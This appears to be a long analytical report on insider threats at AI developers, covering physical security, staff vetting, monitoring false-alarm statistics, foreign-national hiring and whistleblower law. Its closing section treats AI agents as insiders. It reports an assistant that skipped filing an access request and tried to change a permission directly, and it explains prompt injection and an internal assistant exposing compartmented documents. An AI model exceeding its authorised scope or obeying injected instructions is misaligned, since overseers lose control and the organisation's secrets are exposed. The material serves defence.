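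The official history of the Manhattan Project recorded more than 1,500 leaks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). That is about one known leak for every 400 people who worked on the project. The history attributed the secrecy that held more to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers than to fear of punishment.

AI developers can copy the Manhattan Project's physical security more easily than the loyalty of its staff. Their own staff are not at war, come from many countries and can leave for a nearby competitor. Groves could also break the single goal of building a bomb into parts, while an AI researcher often can't predict which other team's result will matter to her. The Manhattan Project therefore shows that a huge secret programme can succeed with compartments, but it probably understates how much they would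 hamper research at an AI developer. It better supports Oppenheimer's compromise, in which a small group shares freely within a well-protected space.

Withholding publications can also alert rivals to secret research. In 1940 Soviet physicists guessed that the United States had a nuclear programme when the names of leading scientists disappeared from international journals. An AI developer that suddenly stops one team from publishing gives its rivals a similar clue.

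### Rooms, devices and conversations

In tests at 46 companies in eight countries in 2016, friendly hackers captured sensitive information in 91 per cent of attempts just by looking around. About half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. In 2014, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recovered intelligible speech from high-speed video of a crisp packet, because sound makes light objects vibrate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite both studies. A developer should worry first about visible screens, since reading one needs no equipment.

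RAND's ISL3 requires clear desks and protection against people looking through windows. At ISL4, staff leave phones and other personal electronics outside sensitive areas, discuss the most valuable ideas in soundproof rooms and are searched when they leave. These rules work fairly well against an engineer who wants to take notebooks or drives to his next job, but a search can't detect a technique that a researcher has memorized.

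Someone who wants a research idea may just ask an employee about it. Mint reported that OpenAI's staff training includes a scenario in which a stranger with a child keeps turning up at a playground and asks a parent about work. The company also tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office, which makes them harder to pick out. Such warnings are easy to give and can help an honest employee notice that a conversation has gone too far, but they don't help with an employee who wants to talk.

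AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* reports that someone wrapped a recorder in toilet paper and hid it behind a television at OpenAI. RAND recommends sensors that detect unusual radio signals, but a recorder that only saves sound to a memory card may not give off a signal they would pick up. To find one, people have to look behind furniture and inside equipment.

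How much a hidden recorder can capture depends on how often staff search the room. If they search every seven days and someone plants a device at a random moment, it will record for three and a half days on average before the next search. An insider who knows the schedule can plant it just after a search and get the full week. Searching at unpredictable times removes this advantage, and searching just before an important meeting helps protect that conversation.

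A camera inside the room would help identify the culprit, but it might also film the whiteboard. In 2021, intruders accessed video from customers of the security-camera company Verkada, an incident RAND cites as an example of spying through other people's devices. A camera in the corridor, pointed at the door, would identify visitors without recording the meeting.

### Limits on internal search

A search tool can help an insider even if it never opens a secret file. Abdulrahman Alfozan allegedly used OpenAI's internal tool to look for executives' rooms and to ask about room capacities, calendars and meetings with outside partners, according to AP and National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*. Each of these facts is harmless in an ordinary office, but a spy could combine them to work out where and when to place a recorder.

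The tool should therefore return only results that the user has permission to open, and hide the titles of everything else. A title such as "Why the new data order saves a third of our compute" reveals most of what a rival wants to know. RAND's meaningless codewords for compartments help, because a calendar entry for a meeting about "Alpine" reveals very little to someone outside the compartment. Calendars could also show most staff only that a room is busy. Any AI assistant that searches on behalf of staff needs the same limits.

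These rules make it harder to place a recorder well and stop a departing engineer from collecting documents from teams he never worked in. They don't protect a trick that a researcher already knows. They also make it harder for people to find out through search that a colleague has already solved their problem. Developers could reduce this difficulty by listing a contact for each broad subject, though at ISL5 even the contacts' names would be secret.

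Search records are useful as well. If someone repeatedly searched for executives' meetings but had no part in arranging them, the security team would have reason to ask why. An alert on every calendar query would overwhelm the team, since people book rooms all day.

### Departing staff, trade secrets and general skill

RAND's exit procedures begin at ISL2. The developer closes the departing employee's accounts, collects devices, confirms that no files remain in private accounts and reminds the employee of any confidentiality agreement. These steps work well for files and can also expose an innocent mistake, such as an old copy on a home computer. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that former employees may not realise that something they know is a company secret.

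In the United States, information is a trade secret only if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. An employee who memorises a trade secret instead of copying it still isn't free to use it. But employees who leave may take their general skill with them, including what they learned about their profession on the job, and the line between this and a trade secret isn't always clear. California, where many AI developers are based, also voids most agreements that forbid people to join a competitor.

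The departing engineer's ability to recognise and stabilise an unstable training run is a general skill, even if he developed it entirely at one company. The exact settings that his team found for a particular model are probably a trade secret. Knowledge of what failed is harder to classify. If he tells his new colleagues not to bother with a certain method, he may save them months, and he may sincerely regard this as good judgement. Neither employer is likely to be able to prove where the judgement came from.

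xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how hard it is to hold the new employer responsible. xAI claimed that eight of its former employees had taken source code and other confidential information when they left for OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin first dismissed the claim because xAI had alleged nothing about OpenAI's own conduct, according to Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*. xAI amended its complaint, and Lin dismissed it again on 15 June 2026, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). This time xAI could not try again. It had still not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*.

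The ruling means that hiring people who may hold a competitor's secrets is not enough to make a company liable. It did not establish that the former employees had taken nothing, or make taking files legal. That limit on liability is sensible, because without it experienced researchers would be almost impossible to hire, but it gives a developer little protection when the secret is in someone's memory and any use of it would happen inside a rival's systems.

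When a researcher leaves a developer knowing a decisive trick, the law would probably protect that secret if the developer could prove that she used it. If algorithmic improvements halve the computing required every eight months, a trick that cuts computing by a third is equivalent to nearly five months of ordinary progress. The developer could therefore offer her several months of paid leave before she starts elsewhere, to give the rest of the field time to catch up. She could refuse, and even if she accepted, the trick might still help her new employer if nobody there had found it.

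Compartment-specific agreements are a cheaper precaution. They identify the ideas a researcher must not share, and they give the company evidence that it treated those ideas as secret. An agreement that claims everything she learned at work serves neither purpose, because she can't follow it without giving up her profession. The developer also has to explain how its secrets differ from her general experience while she still works there, because after she leaves she will have to tell them apart herself, perhaps in the middle of a meeting with her new colleagues.

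## Vetting and monitoring research staff

Once a researcher has left with an idea in her head, whether it stays secret depends mostly on her honesty. A developer therefore has to vet people as well as guard files, and the central rule of zero trust, that no approval is permanent, suggests vetting them more than once. Aviv Nahum, who sells insider-risk software, argued in Mint that the usual approach of verifying someone's identity and then trusting whatever they do can miss a threat that develops over time.

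A developer can't apply zero trust to people quite as it does to machines. It can verify which software an accelerator is running, but it has no equivalent test of a researcher's loyalty. It can recheck her circumstances and conduct, such as her debts, second jobs and downloads, but it has to guess her intentions. She will also notice the checks, and may leave if she finds them insulting.

### Screening and graded access

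The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues assigns every job to one of five sensitivity levels, based on how much access the job gives to protected models and critical infrastructure. The developer reviews these assignments each year and whenever a job changes. The draft leaves the full details to a separate document but gives the main requirements.

| Level | Checks | Monitoring | Obligations added |
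|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (level 1 is ordinary company access) | Disclosure form and basic checks, repeated every 18 months at level 1 | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | Confidentiality agreement, acceptance of monitoring |
| 3 | Deeper checks | More intensive | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Verified interviews with the employee and referees | More intensive again | Giving notice of travel, accepting two-party control |
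| 5 (people with custody of the weights) | The same interviews, with checks repeated every 13 months | Intensive monitoring of work on compartmented systems | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving |

Only people at level 5 may enter the most secure areas without an escort, and two of them must be there at all times.

The disclosure form is a private version of the SF-86, the long questionnaire the US government gives to applicants for sensitive posts. A company can check the answers only against sources it may lawfully use. It can confirm a degree or find a court record, but it can't look up what an intelligence agency knows about the applicant's friends. Thiergart and colleagues describe their scheme as the closest a private company can feasibly get to a government clearance.

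Developers can't simply apply for security clearances for their staff. RAND explains that a government agency has to sponsor each applicant, whose job must require access to classified information. Most work on a commercial model involves none. *AI Security Priorities* lists vetting adapted to sensitive AI work as an area where government and industry should cooperate, though the experts it consulted did not rank it among their ten most important.

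Screening before hiring works best against people who apply under a false identity, because investigators can check their story. It is much less effective against someone who is honest when hired and changes later. Linwei Ding had worked at Google for about three years before his first known upload.

The forms would also be an attractive target for spies, since they would list the debts, foreign relatives and past troubles of everyone with access to the weights. In 2015 the American government disclosed that intruders had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. The SL5 draft calls for the form at all five levels. A developer might sensibly ask much less of staff at level 1, so that a breach would expose less information about them.

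### Checks that continue after hiring

The US government traditionally reinvestigated people with clearances every five to ten years. It has been moving to continuous vetting, in which automated systems check records at intervals from a day to a year, according to a presentation by the Energy Department's Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security. Agencies combine the results with security violations, records of computer use and reports that employees must make about themselves.

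If an employee's circumstances change at a random moment, the next check comes, on average, after half the interval between checks. That is two and a half to five years under the old government system and six and a half months for an employee at level 5 of the SL5 draft. Automated checks can shorten the delay further, but only for changes that leave a record, such as a bankruptcy in court files, and not for a quiet approach by a foreign officer.

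The developer depends on employees to report such approaches. Dishonest employees won't. Ding, for example, didn't tell Google about either of his Chinese companies. A reporting rule still gives honest employees a routine way to mention something odd. If a hidden business later comes to light, the developer can also act on the broken rule without first proving a theft.

Abdulrahman Alfozan would have looked like a good candidate on paper. He had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked at Meta and lived in the United States for more than a decade, according to Infobae's *El arresto de un ingeniero de OpenAI reavivó temores sobre la contratación* (2026), a translated Washington Post report. He was also a part-time partner in a venture capital fund that lists a member of the Saudi royal family as a partner. Level 3 of the SL5 draft would have restricted the second job and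 required him to report foreign contacts. But many honest engineers invest in the region they come from, and OpenAI could not have predicted from the connection whether he would later hide a recorder, which he denies doing.

Behavioural monitoring adds evidence from employees' work, such as downloads, door records and searches. Software compares these with the employee's own past or with colleagues in similar jobs. Thiergart and colleagues want information security, personnel security, legal, human resources and physical security staff to pool what they know, and to suspend access if the signs of risk are strong enough. Pooling helps because each sign is usually weak on its own. For example, a large download is worth investigating if the employee resigns within a week, though either event alone would mean little.

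The UK government (2021) uses the term "aftercare" for what companies owe to staff who hold security clearances. It includes monitoring and disciplinary procedures, as well as welfare and a good security culture. Welfare support can improve security because an employee with gambling debts or a threatened relative may turn to the employer for help before a rival state's recruiter offers it. But if the employer removes access whenever someone admits such a problem, staff will learn to hide their problems.

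Departures are the most predictable time for theft. The engineer whom xAI sued allegedly copied files days before he resigned. A developer can avoid singling anyone out by reviewing the activity of everyone who leaves, but the review has to go back a long way. If Google had checked only the three months before Ding's planned flight in January 2024, it would have found the December files but missed the main uploads, which ended in May 2023. For people at level 5, at least in California, restrictions after departure would have to focus on protecting secrets rather than limiting where they work next.

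### Counterintelligence hiring and training

Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024 (Ma, 2026, *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*). OpenAI hired 22 in 2026 and nine in 2025, and Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. Reuters compiled the figures from data provided by Revelio Labs, a workforce-data company.

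The rise is steep, but the figures measure hiring, not spies caught, and the companies were growing quickly anyway. The category may also be broad. Ma mentions a vacancy at Anthropic for a threat-intelligence engineer, a job that often involves tracking outside hackers. Constantin gives more direct evidence of internal monitoring and reports that Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles, in which they watch the company's own staff. Former intelligence officers should be good at recognising a foreign service's methods, but they may have less experience with engineers who steal to get a better job, and the known cases involve more of these engineers.

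Developers also train ordinary staff to recognise when outsiders are trying to get information from them. OpenAI's sessions warn that outsiders may offer employees money, eavesdrop on them in cafés or try to seduce them, and Anthropic and Google give similar warnings, according to Mint. OpenAI tells staff about an American diplomat in Russia who turned away a woman who came to his hotel room with champagne. The spies then sent another woman, and later a young man.

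Real approaches are probably more mundane. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative quoted by Ma, says they may begin at a conference or through a business introduction. He lists some signs: a relationship that moves unusually fast, repeated questions about sensitive business, requests to meet influential colleagues, and encouragement to keep secrets. These signs also occur in ordinary friendships and careers, but a mistaken report about a stranger does little harm because the stranger doesn't lose a job. Training staff to spot them is therefore easier to justify than monitoring colleagues, even without data on how many approaches it stops.

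Executives may need the training most. O'Neill advises giving other people a way to intervene when the boss won't listen, because an executive may be too emotionally involved to listen by the time security staff raise a concern.

### Why most alarms will be false

Suppose a developer has 3,000 staff, three of whom are spies. Its monitoring catches 80 per cent of spies and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everybody else. On average it will flag 2.4 spies and about 30 honest people, so only about 7 per cent of those flagged are spies. Most flags are wrong, even though the monitoring rarely flags an honest person, because honest staff outnumber spies by almost a thousand to one.

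The share of flagged people who would be spies depends on how many spies there are and how often the system flags honest staff. The table shows this share, with the detection rate kept at 80 per cent.

| Spies among 3,000 staff | 5% of honest staff flagged | 1% flagged | 0.1% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 3% | 21% |
| 3 | 2% | 7% | 44% |
| 30 | 14% | 45% | 89% |

A developer cannot control how many spies it employs, so it has to reduce false alarms. It can do so by raising the threshold for flagging someone, but the system will then miss more spies. Even a 1 per cent false-alarm rate adds up if the system runs continuously. If it checked everyone monthly and each month's errors were independent, it would flag about 11 per cent of honest staff, or 340 people, at least once in a year. In practice, it would probably flag the same honest people repeatedly, such as researchers who work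 at night or whose projects need unusual data.

The flag is still useful because it raises the chance that someone is a spy from one in 1,000 to about one in 14. That is enough to justify a closer look, but far from enough to justify dismissal. If the developer suspended all 32 people, it would lose the work of 30 honest ones. If first reviews took two days each, one investigator could get through the list in about three months.

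That first review should be quiet and easy to undo. An investigator can check whether the person's project explains the activity and, if necessary, limit their ability to make copies while they keep working. Suppose this review also catches 80 per cent of the spies referred to it, and wrongly keeps 5 per cent of the honest people under suspicion. About 1.9 spies and 1.5 honest people would remain, so more than half of the suspects would be spies. However, the two stages together would catch only 64 per cent of spies. The calculation also assumes that the review uses different evidence from the software. If the software flagged someone for a trip to China and the reviewer is suspicious for the same reason, the second stage adds nothing.

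David Cattler, who until 2025 led the agency that screens people for American security clearances, told C4ISRNET (2026) that automated tools are very useful for finding patterns in large datasets, but that their role is to help human analysts judge context and intent. Human judgment is especially important at a developer that uses its own AI models to search staff records, because a fluent summary can make weak evidence look strong.

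The 80 and 1 per cent figures are invented, and measuring the real ones would be hard. A developer can estimate the false-alarm rate fairly well after investigating enough flags, but it would need many known spies to estimate the detection rate. If a system had caught four of five known spies, its true detection rate could plausibly be between 28 and 99 per cent. Tests in which employees pretend to steal can help, but the system may not catch real spies at the same rate.

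The NIST security catalogue, as quoted by Thiergart and colleagues, refers to "compelling evidence" that workplace behaviour such as continuing disgruntlement and conflicts with colleagues often precedes some types of insider crime. But a developer needs to know how likely a disgruntled employee is to become an insider threat, which it cannot infer from the share of past insiders who were disgruntled. If two of the three spies and 10 per cent of honest staff were disgruntled, fewer than 1 per cent of the disgruntled employees would be spies.

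Visible discontent is probably more useful for detecting saboteurs with a grudge, such as the ByteDance intern accused of sabotage, than for detecting planted spies, who have every reason to be pleasant. Official vetting has also missed spies despite repeated chances to catch them. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who began selling secrets to Moscow in 1985, passed two lie-detector tests before his arrest in 1994.

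Warning signs also become much clearer once investigators know whom to suspect. Cameras recorded Alfozan near the executive conference room nearly a dozen times in September 2026, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). Those visits look suspicious after the discovery of a recorder, but an earlier alert for everyone who walked past the room that often in a month might have flagged half the people on the floor.

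### The dispute over foreign nationals

Alfozan's arrest revived an argument about whom American developers should employ. The day after prosecutors announced the arrest, Palmer Luckey, who runs the weapons company Anduril, and Shaun Maguire, an investor at Sequoia Capital, repeated their view that the industry should focus on hiring American citizens. Maguire accused Silicon Valley of extreme naivety about foreign spying, Infobae reports. In November Amy Kremer, who chairs the campaign group Humans First, also raised security concerns about AI companies employing foreign nationals, according to Mint.

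OpenAI employees worried that the Trump administration would press the company to stop hiring foreigners. In April Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, had called foreign AI staff a national strategic asset and argued for giving them a faster route to citizenship. She said that only half of the world's 300 leading AI researchers were American.

Other counts support her view that developers depend on foreign talent. As of July 2023, about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or had studied abroad, according to research cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. In 2024, 38 per cent of researchers presenting papers at leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. These figures cover the research field, not the staff of particular developers, which don't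 publish equivalent figures.

#### What export law requires

American export rules already restrict some work by foreign staff. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The company may need a licence, and if so, must keep the employee away from the controlled work until it has one.

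This rule is harder to apply to a model, because a model can generate information that nobody has stored. An evaluator testing whether an unreleased model can help build a weapon might receive controlled technical data in its answer. Just Security therefore recommends that developers log staff prompts to internal models and the models' responses, since a record of opened files would not show such a release.

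In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to models as a whole. It required Anthropic to have a licence to give any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation. Just Security, citing The Information, reports that officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff at American developers from frontier models but dropped the idea after the industry objected.

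Under these rules, a foreign person is someone who is not an American citizen or permanent resident and does not have refugee status or asylum. Alfozan, whose case revived the debate, was a permanent resident, so neither the deemed-export rule nor a policy using the same definition would have covered him.

#### The case for risk-based vetting

Just Security proposes that developers use technology control plans, which defence and chip companies have used for decades. The Commerce Department expects such a plan to cover management commitment, physical security, information security, screening, training and self-evaluation. Screening would depend on how much damage a person's access could do:

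- Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and of official sanctions lists.
- People who query unreleased models or run cyber or weapons evaluations would undergo a deeper review of their foreign contacts.
- The few who could move the weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the strictest checks, including a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting.

The middle group may be larger than the proposal suggests, because many employees of a frontier developer use unreleased models every day. The review of contacts follows a weapons export rule under which nationality alone doesn't bar someone from access. Reviewers instead consider regular travel to certain countries, business ties there, and continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals. A Chinese researcher who phones her parents every Sunday has continuing contact with Chinese nationals. Unless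 reviewers distinguish between parents and officials, the test could in effect screen people by nationality, the criterion it was designed to replace.

NIST's guidance for reviewing research partnerships has a similar problem. It sensibly treats undisclosed ties to a harmful foreign organisation as more serious than the mere possibility of foreign influence, and proprietary research as riskier than basic science. But it also suggests asking about foreign education and foreign publications, which would flag a large share of the world's good AI researchers.

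Even under the proposal, Chinese nationals would face the tightest restrictions. Commerce can grant licences for them individually, but the rules for weapons technology set a presumption of refusal. Just Security accepts that developers may have to exclude some staff from tests designed to produce weapons-related answers, while still letting them use models in general. This is a reasonable compromise if the developer can keep the two kinds of work apart. Keeping them apart is harder on a small evaluation team, where everyone needs to see the results.

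California law requires an employer that commissions an outside report on someone's character or background to tell them the nature and scope of the inquiry, get their written permission and let them ask for a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment of themselves. Just Security suggests that federal agencies could keep the sensitive information and give developers only a recommendation.

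Most people with a bad report won't be spies, though Lyons has a point about those who are. The right to see the report lets an honest applicant explain that the records are about somebody else with the same name, and a secret recommendation would take that chance away. A fairer arrangement would show her the factual records, keep intelligence sources secret, and let an independent reviewer see both.

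#### Citizenship rules and discrimination law

A company can't simply copy a defence contractor's hiring rules, because Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by national origin. Rejecting an American citizen because she was born in Shanghai would normally be illegal. The law makes an exception for jobs in which a federal security programme sets requirements that the applicant doesn't meet.

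The Immigration and Nationality Act also stops most employers from preferring citizens to many permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum, though it doesn't give people on temporary work visas the same protection. An employer may insist on citizenship if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. Unless the government imposed such a requirement, a developer that strictly followed Luckey and Maguire's advice would be on weak legal ground for most of its jobs.

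The NIST security catalogue, as listed by Open Security Architecture, includes an optional control on citizenship that an organisation can apply to particular kinds of information. The personnel section of the SL5 draft doesn't use this control, even though the draft is meant to stop the most capable states.

#### The China Initiative

From 2018 to 2022, the US Justice Department looked for spies among scientists with Chinese connections through a programme called the China Initiative. Prosecutors charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud and later dropped nearly all of the charges, according to C4ISRNET. In 2021 they charged Gang Chen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, over alleged undisclosed ties to China, and they abandoned the case a year later.

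Although a dropped charge doesn't prove innocence, the number of failed cases is a serious warning, because prosecutors bring charges only after an investigation and should make far fewer mistakes than monitoring software. Fraud cases of this kind typically concern what a scientist wrote on a grant form, and investigators who look hard enough at any large group will find some bad paperwork. A developer that searched the records of its Chinese staff more thoroughly than everyone else's would therefore find more violations among them, and might take this as proof that the extra scrutiny was justified.

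It is harder to say how many people left the country because of the programme, since suspicion, lost funding and better offers can all lead a scientist to leave and often occur together. The Federation of American Scientists argues that large cuts to research funding have given talented people another reason to leave, and that other countries have become better at attracting them, notably in AI. Each such departure is also a security loss for a developer, since a researcher who goes home because she feels unwelcome takes years of know-how with her, even if she steals nothing.

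Nationality is a poor filter, although supporters of exclusion are right that a state can more easily put pressure on someone whose family it controls. Suppose 600 of the 3,000 staff come from one country and, to favor the case for exclusion, two of the three spies are among them. Barring all 600 would remove 598 honest people along with the two spies, and leave the third spy in place. Monitoring only that group with the same test would flag about 1.6 spies and six honest people, so nearly four in five suspects would be innocent. Checks based on a person's access, with foreign pressure as one factor among several, would avoid losing most of the 598 honest people and would also cover the third spy.

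In September 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill that would require AI companies that work with the Pentagon to report how they vet their staff, according to Infobae. That would be a modest and useful step, provided the reports describe methods rather than individuals. Government involvement in vetting also carries a risk. In March, a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, told a court that Anthropic's reliance on staff with ties to China was one of the concerns behind the department's dispute with the company. An agency that helps vet a developer's staff should not be able to use their files against the developer in such a dispute.

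### Whistleblowers and critics

Suppose a safety researcher believes that her company is hiding bad test results from a regulator. She opens 40 files outside her usual work, argues with her manager and contacts a lawyer late at night. Each of these acts could raise an alarm, and together they look much like the behaviour of someone about to sell secrets. If staff must let the developer log what they ask its models, the log may even include a question she asked about whistleblower law.

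The monitoring team could identify an employee who wants to report altered test results before she has disclosed anything. The company might treat her well, but she can't know that in advance and may keep quiet. A report that is never made leaves no record, so this harm is much harder to count than a leak. Monitoring can also protect her, since an access log may later be proof that the test results existed and that somebody altered them.

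Several laws protect disclosures, although each has gaps:

- The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It doesn't cover a dangerous practice that breaks no law.
- Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code bans retaliation against employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation, either to the government or to someone in the company with authority over them.
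- California's SB 53 goes further for frontier AI. It covers staff who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk even if no other law has been broken. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel.
- In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act.

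SB 53's protection is the most relevant to a researcher at a Californian developer, but it may not cover an engineer outside the safety teams, even if she finds the hidden results. None of these laws gives general protection for telling the public. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI employee arrested over alleged planting of listening device* describes Jacob Coxon as a whistleblower for his claim about Chinese spies. He may be one in the ordinary sense, but these laws would usually not protect a claim made on a podcast.

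The laws mostly punish retaliation after it happens and don't specify how a developer should run its monitoring, so the design of the programme matters at least as much as the laws. Under the NIST text in the SL5 draft, lawyers and a privacy official should take part, because personnel records raise serious privacy concerns. This helps, but the lawyers, human resources staff and security managers in the draft's insider-threat team normally report to the executives a whistleblower might accuse.

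A developer can protect critics by separating powers, much as it does to protect model weights. The anonymous channel should run on a system that the monitoring team can't read. Before opening an employee's messages, an investigator should have to give a written reason and get approval from someone outside the security department. The developer should log these searches as carefully as access to a checkpoint, because investigators are insiders too, with unusually wide access to other employees' private information. If a complaint concerns a senior executive, the board should make any decisions about the person who complained.

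Rules against bias in vetting need enforcement. ODNI's *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024), which apply to US government agencies, require vetting staff to treat people with "fairness, dignity, and respect" and forbid unlawful discrimination. A developer could easily adopt the same wording, but someone independent would have to check whether investigators followed it.

An outside auditor could check whether a monitoring programme singles out staff who raise safety concerns by comparing the people under investigation with the whole workforce. If 60 of 3,000 employees had raised such concerns, a random group of 32 suspects would include fewer than one of them on average. If the auditor found six, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The cause might be a manager using the programme against critics, or software that flagged disagreement as a warning sign. The auditor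 could make the same comparison for nationality. Both checks would require access to closed cases as well as open ones, because a researcher cleared after three months under suspicion may already have stopped raising concerns.

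## AI agents that work with staff access

Monitoring staff only works if the developer can tell which actions were theirs. AI agents make this harder, because researchers now delegate part of their work to systems that write code, start experiments and search company files. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude had "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Nobody outside the company has checked these figures, and the second is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Even if the true shares are much lower, agents probably make a large part of the requests for code and computing inside the company.

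An agent is a new kind of subject for zero trust because it can be as unpredictable as a person and as fast as a program. An ordinary program, such as a nightly backup, does the same thing every time, so an engineer can list what it needs. A person is less predictable but works slowly. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that an agent with broad instructions may try several routes to its goal, use tools or data that nobody expected, and might delete a whole dataset by accident. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) raise the open question of how to apply least privilege to an agent whose necessary actions are hard to foresee.

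### Whether an AI agent can be an insider

*How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (Martin and Mercer, 2025, journal version) compares AI systems with human insiders in detail. The comparison works well for access. Companies deploy AI because it handles large volumes of data quickly, so an agent will tend to have access to more information than an employee. Its access can also grow over time, as an employee's does, for example when a manager widens it so that the agent can finish a task.

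In principle, an AI system could carry out or assist most of the harmful acts that human insiders commit, including theft, leaking and sabotage, although it usually needs other equipment to affect anything physical.

Martin and Mercer argue that AI systems, like people, need checks both before an organisation trusts them and afterwards. An agent that passed its tests may change when it encounters new data, when an outsider interferes with it, or when well-meaning developers keep editing its instructions. Upgrades need particular attention because a developer who puts a new model behind an existing agent account gives it the access granted to the old model.

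AI agents can't be punished the way human insiders can. Linwei Ding's prison sentence may discourage other engineers, but an agent has no career or freedom to lose. Martin and Mercer note that it is unclear whether an AI system can be accountable in any meaningful sense, and that people disagree about who should be accountable instead. They suggest aiming deterrence at the outsiders who might try to plant or manipulate an agent.

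Agents also come in identical copies, which share the same flaws. Suppose each of 1,000 employees has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of being compromised. On average one will be, and the chance that all of them are is practically zero. Now suppose 1,000 agents run the same model, which has a 0.1 per cent chance of having a harmful flaw. The average number of flawed agents is still one, but either none or all 1,000 will have the flaw. Two-party control therefore gives little protection if the second party is another copy of the same model. Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different vendors check one another, which should help unless the models share a weakness. Using identical copies does let a developer withdraw a faulty version everywhere at once.

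A developer can read an agent's instructions and run thousands of automated tests on an exact copy of it, which no employer can do with a researcher, but the results are harder to interpret. Psychologists have studied people for more than a century, and Martin and Mercer point out that no comparable body of knowledge exists for AI. Most vetting checks also have no direct equivalent for agents, which have no debts or criminal records. The closest thing to a CV is the model card, in which the maker describes a model's purpose and test results.

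Calling an agent an insider helps a developer decide what access to give it and how often to check it. The term is misleading if it leads people to look for a motive, or to blame the agent when somebody gave it too much access.

### Three problems that need different defences

An agent can exceed its authority without anyone telling it to. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a company assistant built to file access requests. During a test, someone mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day. The assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permission directly. The main defence is to withhold powers that the task doesn't need. This assistant only had to submit requests, so it didn't need the power to grant them. Several developers disclosed in 2026 that their agents had acted outside their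 authorised scope. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that official guidance still leaves the victims exposed.

An outsider can also deceive an agent through prompt injection, which means putting instructions in a web page or document that the agent then follows as if they came from its user. Security specialists call the deceived agent a confused deputy, a trusted program that uses its own privileges for the wrong party. Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal, quoted in MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight*, recommends putting the controls outside the model, for example in a gateway that monitors inputs and outputs and can cut off access. Limiting the agent's permissions also helps, because it reduces what a deceived agent can misuse.

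A human insider may use an agent to find or gather material that the insider would struggle to get alone. The agent is then working as intended, so its maker may find nothing to fix.

American agencies have begun to distinguish agents that act on their own from agents that someone has directed. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that break its operator's limits. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that this excludes actions caused by prompt injection. The definition would seem to exclude an employee's misuse of an agent too, because a person directed the agent, so a developer that looked only for control incidents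 could miss an insider.

### An assistant that can read more than the person asking

Suppose a developer gives its internal assistant access to 100,000 documents, drawn from every compartment, so that it can help everyone. An employee who selects training data has permission to open 6,000 of them. He asks the assistant why the latest training run needed so much less computing power than planned.

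1. The assistant searches its index and finds the best answer in a design document from a compartment that is closed to him.
2. The document store asks the policy engine whether the assistant may open the file. The engine approves, because the assistant's account covers everything.
3. The assistant summarises the document in three sentences, and he reads them.

The policy engine would have refused the employee if he had asked for the document himself, but it followed its rules and checked the assistant's permissions instead of his. The log shows only that the assistant opened a file it may open dozens of times a day. An employee can get a document's contents through the assistant without knowing that the document exists, which makes such an assistant more useful to a spy than an ordinary search tool, like the one Abdulrahman Alfozan allegedly used to find executives' meeting rooms.

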